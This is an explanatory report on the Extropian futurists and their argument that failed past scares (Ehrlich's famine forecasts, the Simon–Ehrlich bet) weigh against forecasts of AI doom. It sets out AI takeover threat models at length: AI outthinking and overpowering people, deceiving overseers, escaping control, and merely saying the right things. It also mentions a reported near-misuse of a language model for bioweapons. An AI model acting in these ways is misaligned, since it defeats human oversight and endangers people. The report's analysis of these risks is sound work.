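# Population, grey goo, Y2K and AI: the Extropian argument from failed technology scares

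## The Extropians, AI risk and arguments from past cases

The Extropians were a group of mostly American futurists who gathered in the late 1980s around the magazine *Extropy* and soon afterwards around an internet mailing list. They were transhumanists, meaning they wanted people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. Their name comes from "extropy", meant as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. Among other things, they debated superintelligence, a machine mind far more capable than the human one.

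Veterans of that circle now disagree about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined as a teenager, warns that superhuman AI will kill everyone. Several of the movement's founders and early members reject the warning. Critics like them use "AI doom" to mean the view that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. One argument they and their allies make is that people have forecast catastrophe many times before and it did not arrive, so there is little reason to believe such forecasts now. Whether that is a good argument depends partly on what happened in the earlier cases and partly on how much we can learn about a new case from old ones.

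### The movement

Max More, who grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, started the magazine in 1988 with Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow. The first issue had a print run of 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website. The two men also set up the Extropy Institute. Its last president, the artist and designer Natasha Vita-More, who is married to More, dated the founding to 1990 in *Support our future*, her 2006 letter closing the Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom dated it to 1992 in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). The Institute held conferences, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the keynote in 1995.

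The mailing list, which started in 1991, probably mattered more than either the magazine or the conferences. In *Extropy Institute information*, More (1997) told prospective members that it "boils over with lively discussion and debate". Bostrom found the postings very uneven in quality but thought the best were, in some respects, far ahead of anything in books or journals. AI was a regular subject. Early members interviewed in *The AI Doomers* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, remember hoping to merge with intelligent machines rather than compete with them.

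Several people on the list later shaped the debate about AI. Bostrom did much to popularize the idea of superintelligence. He recalled Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, and Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, as two of the list's more thoughtful regulars. Hanson later argued with Yudkowsky at length, and their exchange became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, also belonged to the circle.

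In October 1997, Bostrom suggested on the list that Extropians were transhumanists who also favoured something like anarcho-capitalism, a society that runs on markets without a state. Max More called this misleading, and Bostrom (1997), in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, took it back and apologised. Years later, Bostrom still wrote that the movement began with "a clear libertarian flavor".

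### A movement against doomsayers

The argument from failed forecasts is older than the debate about AI, and in some ways the Extropians began with it. More told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that the 1970s in Britain had been a miserable decade in which "everyone thought the world was going to end". A reporter for The Observer (1995) described a roomful of Extropians in Culver City, California, as devoted to fighting "all that doomy stuff about finite resources".

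More wrote the attitude into the movement's founding text, the *Extropian Principles*. The 1995 version opposed an "apocalyptic environmentalism" that "issues a stream of irresponsible doomsday predictions". More (1998) dropped that sentence from the corresponding passage but still listed Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource* among the first ten books to read. Simon was an economist who held that human ingenuity makes resources more plentiful over time. In the same text, More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", though he refused to "cringe before the unfamiliar".

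Robert Munafo, whose website preserves the *Principles*, makes the historical argument most directly. In *Extropianism*, Munafo presents the whole philosophy as a reply to the "doomsayers" of the 1960s and 1970s, lists failed forecasts of famine and pollution, and explains all of them by saying that the forecasters "didn't anticipate technological progress". That explanation works well for forecasts of shortage, but it is less clear how it applies to forecasts in which technological progress is itself the danger.

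### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky began as the list's most impatient enthusiast for the Singularity, the moment when minds smarter than human ones take over the work of progress, after which nobody can usefully predict what life will be like. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page that offered an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

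He had a philosophical case for this, which he later reconstructed in order to take it apart, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Either life has a meaning or it has none. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero. Let *p* be the chance that life does have meaning. The expected value of any act is then

*p* × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

and since the second term is zero for every act, it makes no difference to the choice between them. One may as well act as though life has meaning. People had failed for thousands of years to work out what the meaning was, so they needed a superintelligence to do it. What if the superintelligence wiped out humanity? Then, on this reasoning, either wiping out humanity was the right thing to do, or nothing was right, in which case building the machine was no worse than not building it. Speed mattered too, because he feared that someone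 would build nanotechnological weapons first.

Yudkowsky later found many flaws in this reasoning. The most relevant to AI was that he had assumed, without noticing, that any mind that worked out what is right would feel bound to do it. Without that assumption, a machine could be vastly intelligent and still pursue something that people would find worthless or horrible.

Yudkowsky changed his view in stages. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he set out the design features that he thought a benevolent AI would need, so by then he accepted that an engineer had to supply the benevolence. But he did not yet feel that the engineer might fail. He says he came to feel this in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything. "I knew I had to stop," he wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). Until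 then he had believed, without quite examining the belief, that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity, everything else would work out without further effort.

This is his own account of his conversion, written years later, and he warns readers that people rebuild their memories each time they recall them. The 1996 message at least confirms where he started. His 2002 resolution was more modest than what he wants now. He still meant to build a superintelligence, but he had decided not to write the code until he knew how to make it safe. He has since given up on that plan too. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a review of an online debate he had with More, Vita-More and Sandberg in January 2026, reports that he now thinks the Friendly AI project failed, because the industry went on to build systems whose workings nobody can inspect.

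### The extinction argument and the calls of 2023

Yudkowsky now argues, with Nate Soares, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that a powerful enough AI would not need malice to kill everyone. They expect that companies racing to make AI more capable will, if they carry on, eventually have a system that can outthink and overpower people. Developers train such a system rather than writing its aims line by line, and they cannot inspect its insides to check that its aims are the ones they intended. Only a small fraction of the aims a powerful mind might have would leave room for human beings. A system with almost any other aim would get more of what it wanted by using the Earth's matter for its own purposes, so that, as Yudkowsky puts it in a clip on The Last Invention, "all the atoms are being used for things that are not running humans". Engineers normally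 learn from their failures, but the first real failure here would kill everyone who might have learned from it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore conclude that nobody should build such a system until somebody knows how to get it right on the first attempt.

In March 2023 these worries reached a much wider public. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so people to sign (Kahn 2023), as was Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent researchers in the field. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

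Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. In a response in *Time* magazine, he argued that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more, so six months would not be enough. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted states to shut down the large clusters of chips on which companies train their models, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as methods improve. In the passage that drew the most attention, he wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban.

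Yudkowsky's remedy conflicts sharply with the *Extropian Principles*, in which More dismissed "coercive central control by self-proclaimed experts". The argument from failed scares, if it succeeds, challenges Yudkowsky's forecast rather than his remedy. A person could accept the forecast but find the remedy intolerable, or reject the forecast but still think some milder precaution sensible.

### Forecasting from similar cases

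That argument challenges the case for AI risk without disputing any particular premise about training, aims or first attempts. How it does this is easiest to see in a more ordinary case.

Suppose a couple want to know how long their kitchen extension will take. Their builder estimates three weeks for the foundations, five for the walls and roof, and six for plumbing, wiring and plaster, which makes fourteen weeks in total. Forecasting from the details of the case itself is called taking the inside view. The couple could instead ignore these details and ask ten neighbours who have had similar extensions built. Suppose eight of the ten extensions were finished late, and the typical job took twenty-two weeks. Forecasting from that record is called taking the outside view. The ten extensions are the reference class, the set of past cases with which the couple compare their own. The base rate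 of late finishes is the share of that class that finished late, which is eight in ten.

Twenty-two weeks is probably the better guess. The builder's estimate leaves out delays like the week of rain, the wrong windows or the electrician's bad back, because nobody knows in advance which will happen. The neighbours' record already includes such delays, so nobody has to predict them. Similarly, someone who cannot find the mistake in Yudkowsky's reasoning might still suspect there is one, having seen other alarming and well-argued forecasts fail for reasons that few people foresaw.

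But the couple had to choose whom to ask. If only three of the ten neighbours used the same builder, and two of those finished on time, the base rate of late finishes becomes one in three. The couple could use those three cases, which resemble theirs more closely, or all ten, which give a larger sample. Arithmetic can't settle that choice. They need some idea of why extensions run late and whether this builder does anything about it, so they have to take some of the inside view before they can use the outside view. Choosing badly matters much more with forecasts that the world will end than with kitchens, and there are fewer past cases to choose from.

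### The argument in steps

The case against AI doom that draws on earlier scares has this form:

1. Past forecasts of technological catastrophe failed.
2. AI doom is a forecast of that kind.
3. So AI doom will probably fail too.

The conclusion is qualified by "probably", so it does not require showing that AI is harmless or that extinction is impossible. A single past forecast that came true would not refute it either, since a base rate can be low without being zero.

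Step 1 is a claim about history. The report tests it case by case in the sections on the population bomb, grey goo (the imagined disaster in which self-copying nanomachines consume the living world), the computer scientist Bill Joy's call to give up certain technologies, and the Y2K computer bug. In each case it matters why the catastrophe did not come. The warning may have been a false alarm about a danger that was never real, or the case may be an averted disaster, in which a real danger did little harm because people acted on the warning. Munafo's list of failed forecasts already includes an awkward case of the second kind, the prediction that American air would keep getting dirtier, which by Munafo's own account failed partly because of regulation. A record full of such cases would be a reason to heed warnings.

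Step 2 places AI doom in the same reference class as the other scares. One ground for doing so is the claim that its adherents, like some religious movements, expect an imminent and total transformation of the world, by ruin or salvation. The section on the charge that AI doom is millenarian covers this claim. A later section covers whether whatever prevented the other catastrophes would help against a superintelligence.

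The inference to step 3 can be weak even if both premises are true. The section on how much a record of failed scares can show discusses this problem. One difficulty specific to this subject is that the record could not include a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

All of this assumes that somebody holds the argument in roughly this form. The Extropian veterans have written and spoken about AI a good deal since 2023, and not all of them make the same comparisons, so this section starts with their own words.

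## What Extropian veterans have said against AI doom since 2023

In June 2023 Max More published an essay on AI called *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. He wanted people to weigh existential risks, meaning dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future, against the good that superintelligence might do. He wanted the law to hold the makers and users of AI liable for the harm they cause, and he listed other measures that would slow AI development compared with doing nothing. But he started from his "proactionary principle", which favours freedom to innovate, and he opposed a central government department for AI.

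In *The rise of AI*, the futurist David Wood (2023) raised three objections to the essay, and More replied in a comment three days later. More hesitated most over the objection about how to work out the odds of disaster.

### Eight conditions

More borrowed a list of conditions from the essayist Rohit Krishnan. For AI to cause a catastrophe, according to the list as Wood gives it, the AI must have real intelligence and goals of its own. It must be able to act in the world, and people must be unable to control it. It has to be the only one of its kind, with a morality alien to ours. It also has to be able to improve itself and to deceive us. If every one of these is necessary, the chance of catastrophe is the eight chances multiplied together. Suppose each is as likely as a coin landing heads:

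0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.004

That is about 0.4%, or one in 256, even though the calculation gives each condition an even chance. But the result is very sensitive to the estimates, and giving each condition a 90% chance raises it to 43%.

The conditions also affect one another. A machine intelligent enough to make long plans is probably also better at deceiving people, which makes it harder to control. So the second number in the calculation should be the chance of the second condition *given that the first holds*, the third should assume that the first two hold, and so on. Suppose the first condition still has a 50% chance, but each of the other seven has a 90% chance once the ones before it hold. The result is 0.5 × 0.9⁷, or about 24%, some sixty times higher than before.

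Krishnan published the list in Strange Loop Canon's *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, with a ninth condition, that the AI develops too fast for anyone to correct it. He modelled his formula on the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate how many detectable civilisations the galaxy holds. He treats the conditions as independent because a machine could, for example, improve itself without doing so quickly. He expects people to allow for any links between the conditions when they choose their numbers, so he isn't very worried about the "multiple-stage fallacy", the mistake of making an event look unlikely by splitting it into many steps and underestimating the probability of each.

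But Krishnan adds that "at the extremes all correlations go to 1", a lesson from finance, where investments that normally move separately can all crash together. He therefore limits the formula to AI that is "smart enough", and excludes a machine so far above us that we would be like dust to it. Yudkowsky warns of a machine that can outthink and overpower everyone, which is much closer to the case Krishnan excludes. The low figure is therefore weakest for the kind of AI More needed it to cover. Krishnan at first thought AI safety concerns were silly, but says that listing the variables made him "vastly more sympathetic" to the people who hold them.

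Some of the conditions are also probably unnecessary. Krishnan mentions the argument, which he finds speculative, that several AIs might coordinate, in which case the dangerous one need not be unique. A machine too powerful for anyone to switch off would no longer need to deceive people. Removing each unnecessary condition doubles the coin-toss figure.

Wood himself objected that things can go wrong in more than one way. Somebody might misconfigure an advanced AI or hack it. It might have a design flaw, meet conditions its makers never expected, or interact badly with other AIs. Wood therefore thinks one should add probabilities rather than multiply them.

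Multiplying is right for the steps along a single route to disaster, because all of them have to happen, and adding is right across routes, because any one of them is enough. Adding overstates the total when more than one route could come about, so for *n* independent routes, each with probability *p*, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten routes at 0.4% each, the total is just under 4%. With ten at 5% each, it is about 40%. So Wood's correction matters a great deal if each route is fairly likely, but less if More is right that each is very unlikely.

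More conceded part of this. He wrote that he "was uneasy about the multiplicative approach" and that, after explaining it in the essay, he had dropped it and listed his own obstacles to an AI disaster instead. He agreed that adding makes sense for the whole range of AI risks, but still thought multiplying was mostly appropriate for AI doom, since that is one specific scenario. However, doom seems to have more than one possible route, since either a hacked system or a badly designed one could end up overpowering everyone.

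Wood also thought More was too gloomy about regulation. Wood is happy to let people learn from their mistakes where a failure would do only local harm, but he wants stricter rules where a failure could ruin everything. More replied that real agencies rarely behave that sensibly, because of their incentives and because the industries they oversee tend to capture them. His example was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

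### The debate of January 2026

Max More, Yudkowsky, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg debated online on 9 January 2026 and did not reach a consensus. Vita-More's invitation in *AI and Human Change* (Vita-More, 2025) had described the four as longtime friends with different views and warned that consensus was not their aim.

More did not claim that the risk was zero, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), the fuller of two published summaries. He argued that not building AI would also lead to deaths, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and advanced AI might be able to stop that. He also thought that a ban would work only under a worldwide authoritarian government, which he considers an existential threat itself. He found Yudkowsky's scenario compelling as a story but not as a proof. He asked why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures,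 would all turn against people, and why some wouldn't settle for good enough or make trade-offs.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, will treat you much as a machine with one objective would. His example was Bill Gates, who wants many different things and still won't give you a billion dollars. This answers the idea that complicated goals are safe, but it doesn't fully answer More's question about many separate AIs, which might get in each other's way.

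More also doubted that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, would lead to superintelligence. He said they were running out of good training data and had done nothing truly novel. The second claim was out of date before the year ended. Yudkowsky's case does not depend on language models, since he expects much the same result from any "black box", a system whose workings its makers cannot inspect.

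Sandberg took the risk more seriously than More did. He accepted that nobody can prove a messy system perfectly safe, but thought that several imperfect safeguards might together be good enough. Engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because every slice has holes but a stack may have none that go all the way through. The arithmetic resembles Krishnan's. If three safeguards fail independently and each stops nine failures in ten, only one failure in a thousand gets past all three. But an intelligent opponent would look for places where the holes line up. Sandberg conceded that the safeguards would eventually fail, and said the practical question was whether people could build enough of them.

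His most immediate worry was people misusing AI. He told the others that he had come close to synthesising a bioweapon with a language model's help, and that a biosecurity researcher who at first dismissed this went pale on hearing more. This anecdote comes from a summary of a conversation, so it is weak evidence about AI, but it shows that at least one Extropian veteran is quite worried.

Vita-More argued for what she calls bilateral alignment, in which people expect machines to respect their preferences and also give some weight to the preferences that machines express. She also favours merging with AI. Mindplex, whose reviewer openly sides with the transhumanists, quotes her telling the others that they were all good people who had known each other for decades but were "not aligned."

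The four agreed on more than one might expect. When Vita-More asked what should happen if a country broke a ban, Yudkowsky imagined North Korea building AI, and the United States and China bombing its data centres with conventional weapons. Sandberg did not find this absurd. He thinks treaties shape behaviour more than people realise, but he expects AI to be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, because it is getting smaller and more efficient while uranium enrichment needs enormous plants. Yudkowsky had some hope for one of Sandberg's favourite ideas, running copies of human brains on computers. He said that many humans start out friendly, and that one can tell whether they stay friendly when they are made smarter. He doesn't think anyone can tell this about an AI that has only learned to say the right things.

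Yudkowsky attributed the quarrel to different predictions rather than different values. Neither summary includes anyone citing earlier failed forecasts of doom to support a prediction.

### Goertzel and Hanson

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel is harder to place in the movement. In *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, Clark (2025) remembers being on a mailing list with Goertzel and Yudkowsky in the late 1990s but doesn't say which list. Goertzel later headed research at Yudkowsky's institute and left on friendly terms after the two failed to reconcile their views.

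Goertzel, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, grants that nobody can be certain AI won't cause human extinction, but he objects to the leap from "we can't rule it out" to "it will almost certainly happen". He agrees with the argument from Yudkowsky's side that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. But he says people will build minds that start with some version of human values and the job of serving at least some humans, rather than pick one at random. He also thinks intelligence and kindness tend to go together in practice. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and show more warmth, and humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals.

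The point about random minds is good, and it shifts the argument to whether training reliably gives a machine human values. Goertzel is encouraged that training influences how language models behave. Yudkowsky's reply in the debate also applies here. He argued that a model's saying the right things is poor evidence of what a far smarter successor will do. The comparison with mammals seems weaker, because humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. Goertzel also says that Yudkowsky and Soares treat beneficial AI as impossible, but a commenter under his essay points out that they don't. Their claim covers AI built with anything like current techniques.

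In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson expects AI to develop under something like ordinary lawful capitalism. Many organisations would supply many competing AIs and test them closely, because owners and customers suffer most of the harm when an AI misbehaves. He thinks fear of punishment and disapproval does more than kindness to keep people law-abiding, and that it could restrain AIs too.

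The scenario he rejects outright is "foom", in which a single AI suddenly finds a way to improve itself enormously, escapes control and kills everyone. He puts the chance of this at "much less than one percent" in a passage that readers debated on the forum LessWrong, under the post *What are reasonable AI fears*. He says that the history of technology has few very sudden advances, few that improve abilities across the board, and few powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. An advance with all three features would be rarer still. This outside-view argument relies on the record of past technologies rather than past forecasts of doom, so it would stand even if every earlier doomsayer had been right to worry.

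Some of those readers replied that disaster doesn't require all of Hanson's assumptions. An AI could have the wrong goals from the start, for instance, rather than acquiring them as it grows, and many people who fear AI expect slower progress than foom. In the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, another post on the forum, one contributor suggests that the good record may be partly luck. During the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, the physicist Richard Feynman prevented an accident by warning that laboratories were storing too much uranium too close together. But it wasn't because of anyone's foresight that such an accident could not have ignited the atmosphere.

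Hanson's figure covers only foom. He thinks a sudden shift to an AI economy is likely enough to be worth insuring against, because most people might starve without insurance. He also thinks AIs may gradually grow richer than humans until humans no longer run civilisation. People who include permanent disempowerment in "AI doom" would count this outcome, but Hanson doubts it would be so terrible if the AIs had earned their position fairly.

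### Who compares AI with what

Max More uses the argument from failed scares in an earlier 2023 essay, *Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress*. According to a summary in *AI Apocalypse*, by the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2023), More says that people have predicted global disasters for centuries, from volcanoes, earthquakes, overpopulation and the climate, and have consistently been wrong. More also thinks people enjoy imagining the apocalypse, which sells books and films. He concludes that we should demand strong evidence before taking such a claim seriously. That is fairly modest, and more defensible than saying that AI doom must be false because the other forecasts were. But volcanoes and earthquakes are poor comparisons for AI. People have always lived with them, so our survival is some evidence of how dangerous they are, but it isn't evidence about a machine that nobody has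 built yet.

Hanson uses history to warn about public opposition to new technology, rather than to list disasters that failed to arrive. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, on Overcoming Bias, he likens the fear of AI to the public's rejection of nuclear energy fifty years ago and of human genetic engineering more recently. He worries that people who see a coming change too vividly will vote to stop it, and then the next one, until progress ends. One reader objected that he and his friends welcome new technology in general but fear AI for specific reasons.

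In the debate, Sandberg compared AI with two dangers he considers real, nuclear weapons and computer viruses. He said that nuclear weapons need control from the top, while antivirus companies and friendly hackers have kept viruses in check without it. He suspects that AI falls somewhere in between. Goertzel cites no past scare in his essay, and neither summary of the debate reports that Vita-More cited one.

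The comparison with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968), comes from allies rather than veterans. Two days after Yudkowsky's article appeared in *Time*, the newsletter Pessimists Archive published Archie McKenzie's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). McKenzie called Yudkowsky a "doomsday cultist" and described him and Ehrlich as fatalists who would never admit a mistake. He also blamed Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, so his comparison is partly about what frightened governments do.

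McKenzie reasonably asks by what date Yudkowsky will admit that he was wrong if the world is still here. Ehrlich gave dates, but Yudkowsky's main forecast depends on somebody building a superhuman AI, so years in which nobody does count neither for nor against it. This makes the forecast hard to test, which is a weakness, but it doesn't mean the forecast has failed. McKenzie does quote one remark with a date in it, that a child conceived in 2022 has "a fair chance" of reaching kindergarten. Such a child would start in 2027 or 2028, and the remark doesn't predict that the child will die before then.

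In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, written for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Ronald Bailey (2023) gives a longer list. Besides Ehrlich, he cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear war. The list also includes S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution, who expected three quarters of animal species to die out by 2000, and the geologist Colin Campbell, who warned in 2002 that a peak in oil production might lead to human extinction. Bailey concludes that people should be skeptical of fears about AI, and quotes Hanson in support of waiting to regulate. Russell fits the list poorly, because the weapons he feared were real and he gave humanity a one-in-four chance, so its survival counts against his estimate but doesn't refute it.

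In an essay for his firm, a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen traced the fear of killer AI to the Greek myth of Prometheus, who brought fire to humanity. The myth may help explain why the fear appeals to people, but unlike a prediction, it can't be checked against what happened. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes the broadest version of the argument, covering nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and AI. It adds the caveat that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the trend.

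None of these lists includes grey goo or Y2K. Both were fears about technology going wrong by itself, so they look more like AI doom than an oil shortage does. Overpopulation is the only case that More, McKenzie, Bailey and Palladium all cite.

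## The population bomb: famine forecasts that failed

When these writers mention overpopulation, they usually have Paul Ehrlich in mind, a Stanford butterfly specialist who helped found the study of how plants and the insects that eat them evolve together. He wrote *The Population Bomb* with his wife Anne after a trip to Delhi in 1966, according to Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026). The book came out in May 1968 and reached its twelfth printing in February 1970. That same month, Johnny Carson gave Ehrlich a full hour of *The Tonight Show* to warn that hundreds of millions of people were about to starve, according to Vox's *The man who bet against humanity — and lost*.

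### What Ehrlich forecast

Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) started from compound growth. If a country has 30 births and 10 deaths a year for every thousand people, its population grows by 20 per thousand, or 2%. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years, in this case 35. Ehrlich put the doubling time at 37 years for the whole world and 20 to 35 years for most poor countries. About 40% of the people in poor countries were under 15, so most of the next generation of parents had already been born.

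Ehrlich thought food production was falling behind population growth. After bad harvests in 1965 and 1966, there was 2% less food per person in the world, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. Population growth had to stop eventually, either because people had fewer children or because more of them died, and he thought it was too late to avoid many of those deaths.

Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* by forecasting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. His dates varied a little. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026) reports that he put the famines between 1970 and 1985 in a 1967 magazine article. A later wording of the book's opening, quoted by Van Den Top (2024) in an article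 also titled *The Population Bomb*, gives "the 1970s and 1980s". A generous reader might therefore extend the forecast to 1990.

Ehrlich was especially gloomy about India. He quoted Raymond Ewell, whom he considered an expert on the country's food supply, as saying that India would add 200 million people by 1980 and could not possibly feed them. Ehrlich added that he had not met anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, "if ever".

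The book also has three scenarios for the following fifteen years or so. In one, Chinese nuclear devices kill more than 100 million Americans. Another ends with cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors of a nuclear war. In the "cheerful" one, perhaps half a billion people starve. Critics shouldn't count these as failed forecasts, because Ehrlich called them "just possibilities, not predictions" and said none would come true as written. But he also said they showed the kinds of disaster that would happen, and he challenged readers to invent a more optimistic one.

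### What happened

For a while, the world's population grew much as Ehrlich expected. It was about 3.5 billion in 1968 and is now more than eight billion. But the death rate fell. Famines in Ethiopia, Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere killed millions of people in the 1970s, rather than hundreds of millions.

A different way of counting can give a total in the hundreds of millions. Ehrlich cited an estimate that 3.5 million people, mostly children, were already starving to death each year, which would come to 210 million deaths over sixty years. That toll would be terrible, but it would reflect the existing death rate continuing, whereas Ehrlich had forecast a sharp increase within about a decade.

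In poor countries, average daily food intake rose from 1,932 calories per person in 1961 to 2,650 in 1998, according to United Nations figures that More's *Superlongevity Without Overpopulation* takes from Ronald Bailey. The share of people in those countries who were starving fell from 45% in 1949 to 18% around the end of the century. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) shows that food supply per person has kept rising since the 1980s.

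India's population grew from 548 million in 1971 to 683 million in 1981, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India*. At that pace, India would add about 175 million people in thirteen years, so Ewell was nearly right about the number of extra people but wrong about whether India could feed them.

Women also began to have fewer children. The average fell from about five per woman in the early 1950s to 3.1 in the early 1990s, and is now a little above two. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year between 1965 and 1970, so Ehrlich published his book at almost exactly the moment when growth was fastest. If the population had kept doubling every 37 years, by 2026 it would have reached

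3.5 billion × 2^(58/37) ≈ 10.4 billion

which is about two billion more than there are.

### Why the famines did not come

The economist Julian Simon, whose book Max More recommended to Extropians, argued that shortages don't last. If copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so builders use less of it, scrap dealers recover more, and manufacturers look for substitutes. Mining companies search for new deposits and reopen mines that weren't worth working at the old price. Many of these people fail and lose money, but some succeed. The Daily Omnivore's *Simon–Ehrlich Wager* (2013) quotes Simon's view that, in the long run, their discoveries make the material cheaper than it was before the shortage.

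It is a mistake to predict when a mineral will run out by dividing its known reserves by annual use, because reserves include only the deposits that people have found and can mine at a profit. In 1950 the world had 19 billion metric tons of iron ore in reserve, according to the Hoover Institution. Over the next fifty years miners dug up 37.6 billion tons, about twice the 1950 reserves, and at the end of that period 140 billion tons were in reserve.

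Prices explain less of the growth in food supply. They do encourage farmers to grow more, but a family with no money can't bid up the price of rice, however hungry it is. Much of the extra grain came from new varieties of wheat and rice, which plant breeders developed with money from governments and charitable foundations. These varieties had short, stiff stems that could hold up heavy heads of grain when farmers used a lot of fertiliser. With irrigation as well, the same field could yield far more. People called this the green revolution. Ehrlich knew about the new varieties in 1968 and called them hopeful, but thought it was too early to know how much they would achieve.

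Birth rates fell for reasons that Ehrlich partly understood. He explained that in industrial countries children had become less useful as farm hands and more expensive to raise, so parents wanted fewer. But he doubted that every poor country could industrialise. Parents also adjust for other reasons, as More points out. When fewer children die, couples don't need to have six to see three grow up. When families move to a city, children cost more and earn less, and contraceptives make it easier for couples to have only as many as they want. Much of this change happened in countries that were still poor.

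### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether raw materials would become more expensive, and let him choose the materials. With two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The bet covered $200 worth of each metal, $1,000 in total. If the same quantities cost more ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would.

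All five metals became cheaper. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by a little over 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The real price of the metals fell by 36%, according to HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?*, by Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, not by the 58% that Ehrlich's $576 cheque might suggest. The two figures are consistent if the cheque was in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices had risen by about 58% over the decade, so metals worth $1,000 in 1980 would have had to cost about $1,580 in 1990 to keep up with inflation. They cost about $1,004, which was $576, or 36%, less. Ehrlich lost mainly because the price of the metals barely changed while other prices rose.

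Simon may have been lucky with the timing of his bet against Ehrlich. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) calculates who would have won the same ten-year bet starting in each year from 1900 to 1998. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 bets, with an average return of 12.8%. The decade they actually bet on was one of the fifteen worst for him, and the decade from 1998 to 2008 was the best. If the bets had run for 25 years, he would still have won 59.5% of them.

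These 99 bets overlap, though. A bet that starts in 1950 covers nine of the same ten years as one that starts in 1951, so Ehrlich can win several bets in a row because of a single boom in metal prices. The data cover only about ten separate decades. When Our World in Data looked at those, one metal at a time, each man won about half of the bets.

Pooley and Tupy replied by measuring prices in hours of work, or how long a blue-collar worker would have to work to buy the metals. On that measure Simon wins 54.2% of the time. But this changes the bet, because the contract didn't mention wages. If a metal's real price rises by 10% while real wages rise by 30%, a worker can buy it with about 15% fewer hours of work, even though it has become more expensive compared with other goods. Hours of work are a good measure of whether people are better off, but a worse one of whether metals are getting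 scarce.

Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, compare Simon's side of the bet to a short sale, in which an investor sells something now and has to buy it back later at the market price. Like any short seller, Simon faced potentially unlimited losses, while Ehrlich could lose no more than the whole value of the metals.

The bet is weak evidence for either man's view, because ten years is too short a period and Ehrlich's main forecast was about food. The longer record favours Simon. According to Our World in Data, real prices for the five metals are now not very different from their 1900 levels, although the world produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel. That would be hard to explain if the metals were running out.

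### What the case meant to Extropians

In April 1997 somebody on the Extropian mailing list had heard that Ehrlich had offered Simon a second bet and that Simon had turned it down. More replied that this was "the reverse of the truth", and that Simon had wanted another bet but Ehrlich had refused. Simon had offered another bet, as More said, but he had also turned down bets from Ehrlich. According to Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a long list of new bets in 1995, and Simon refused them all because they weren't really about human well-being.

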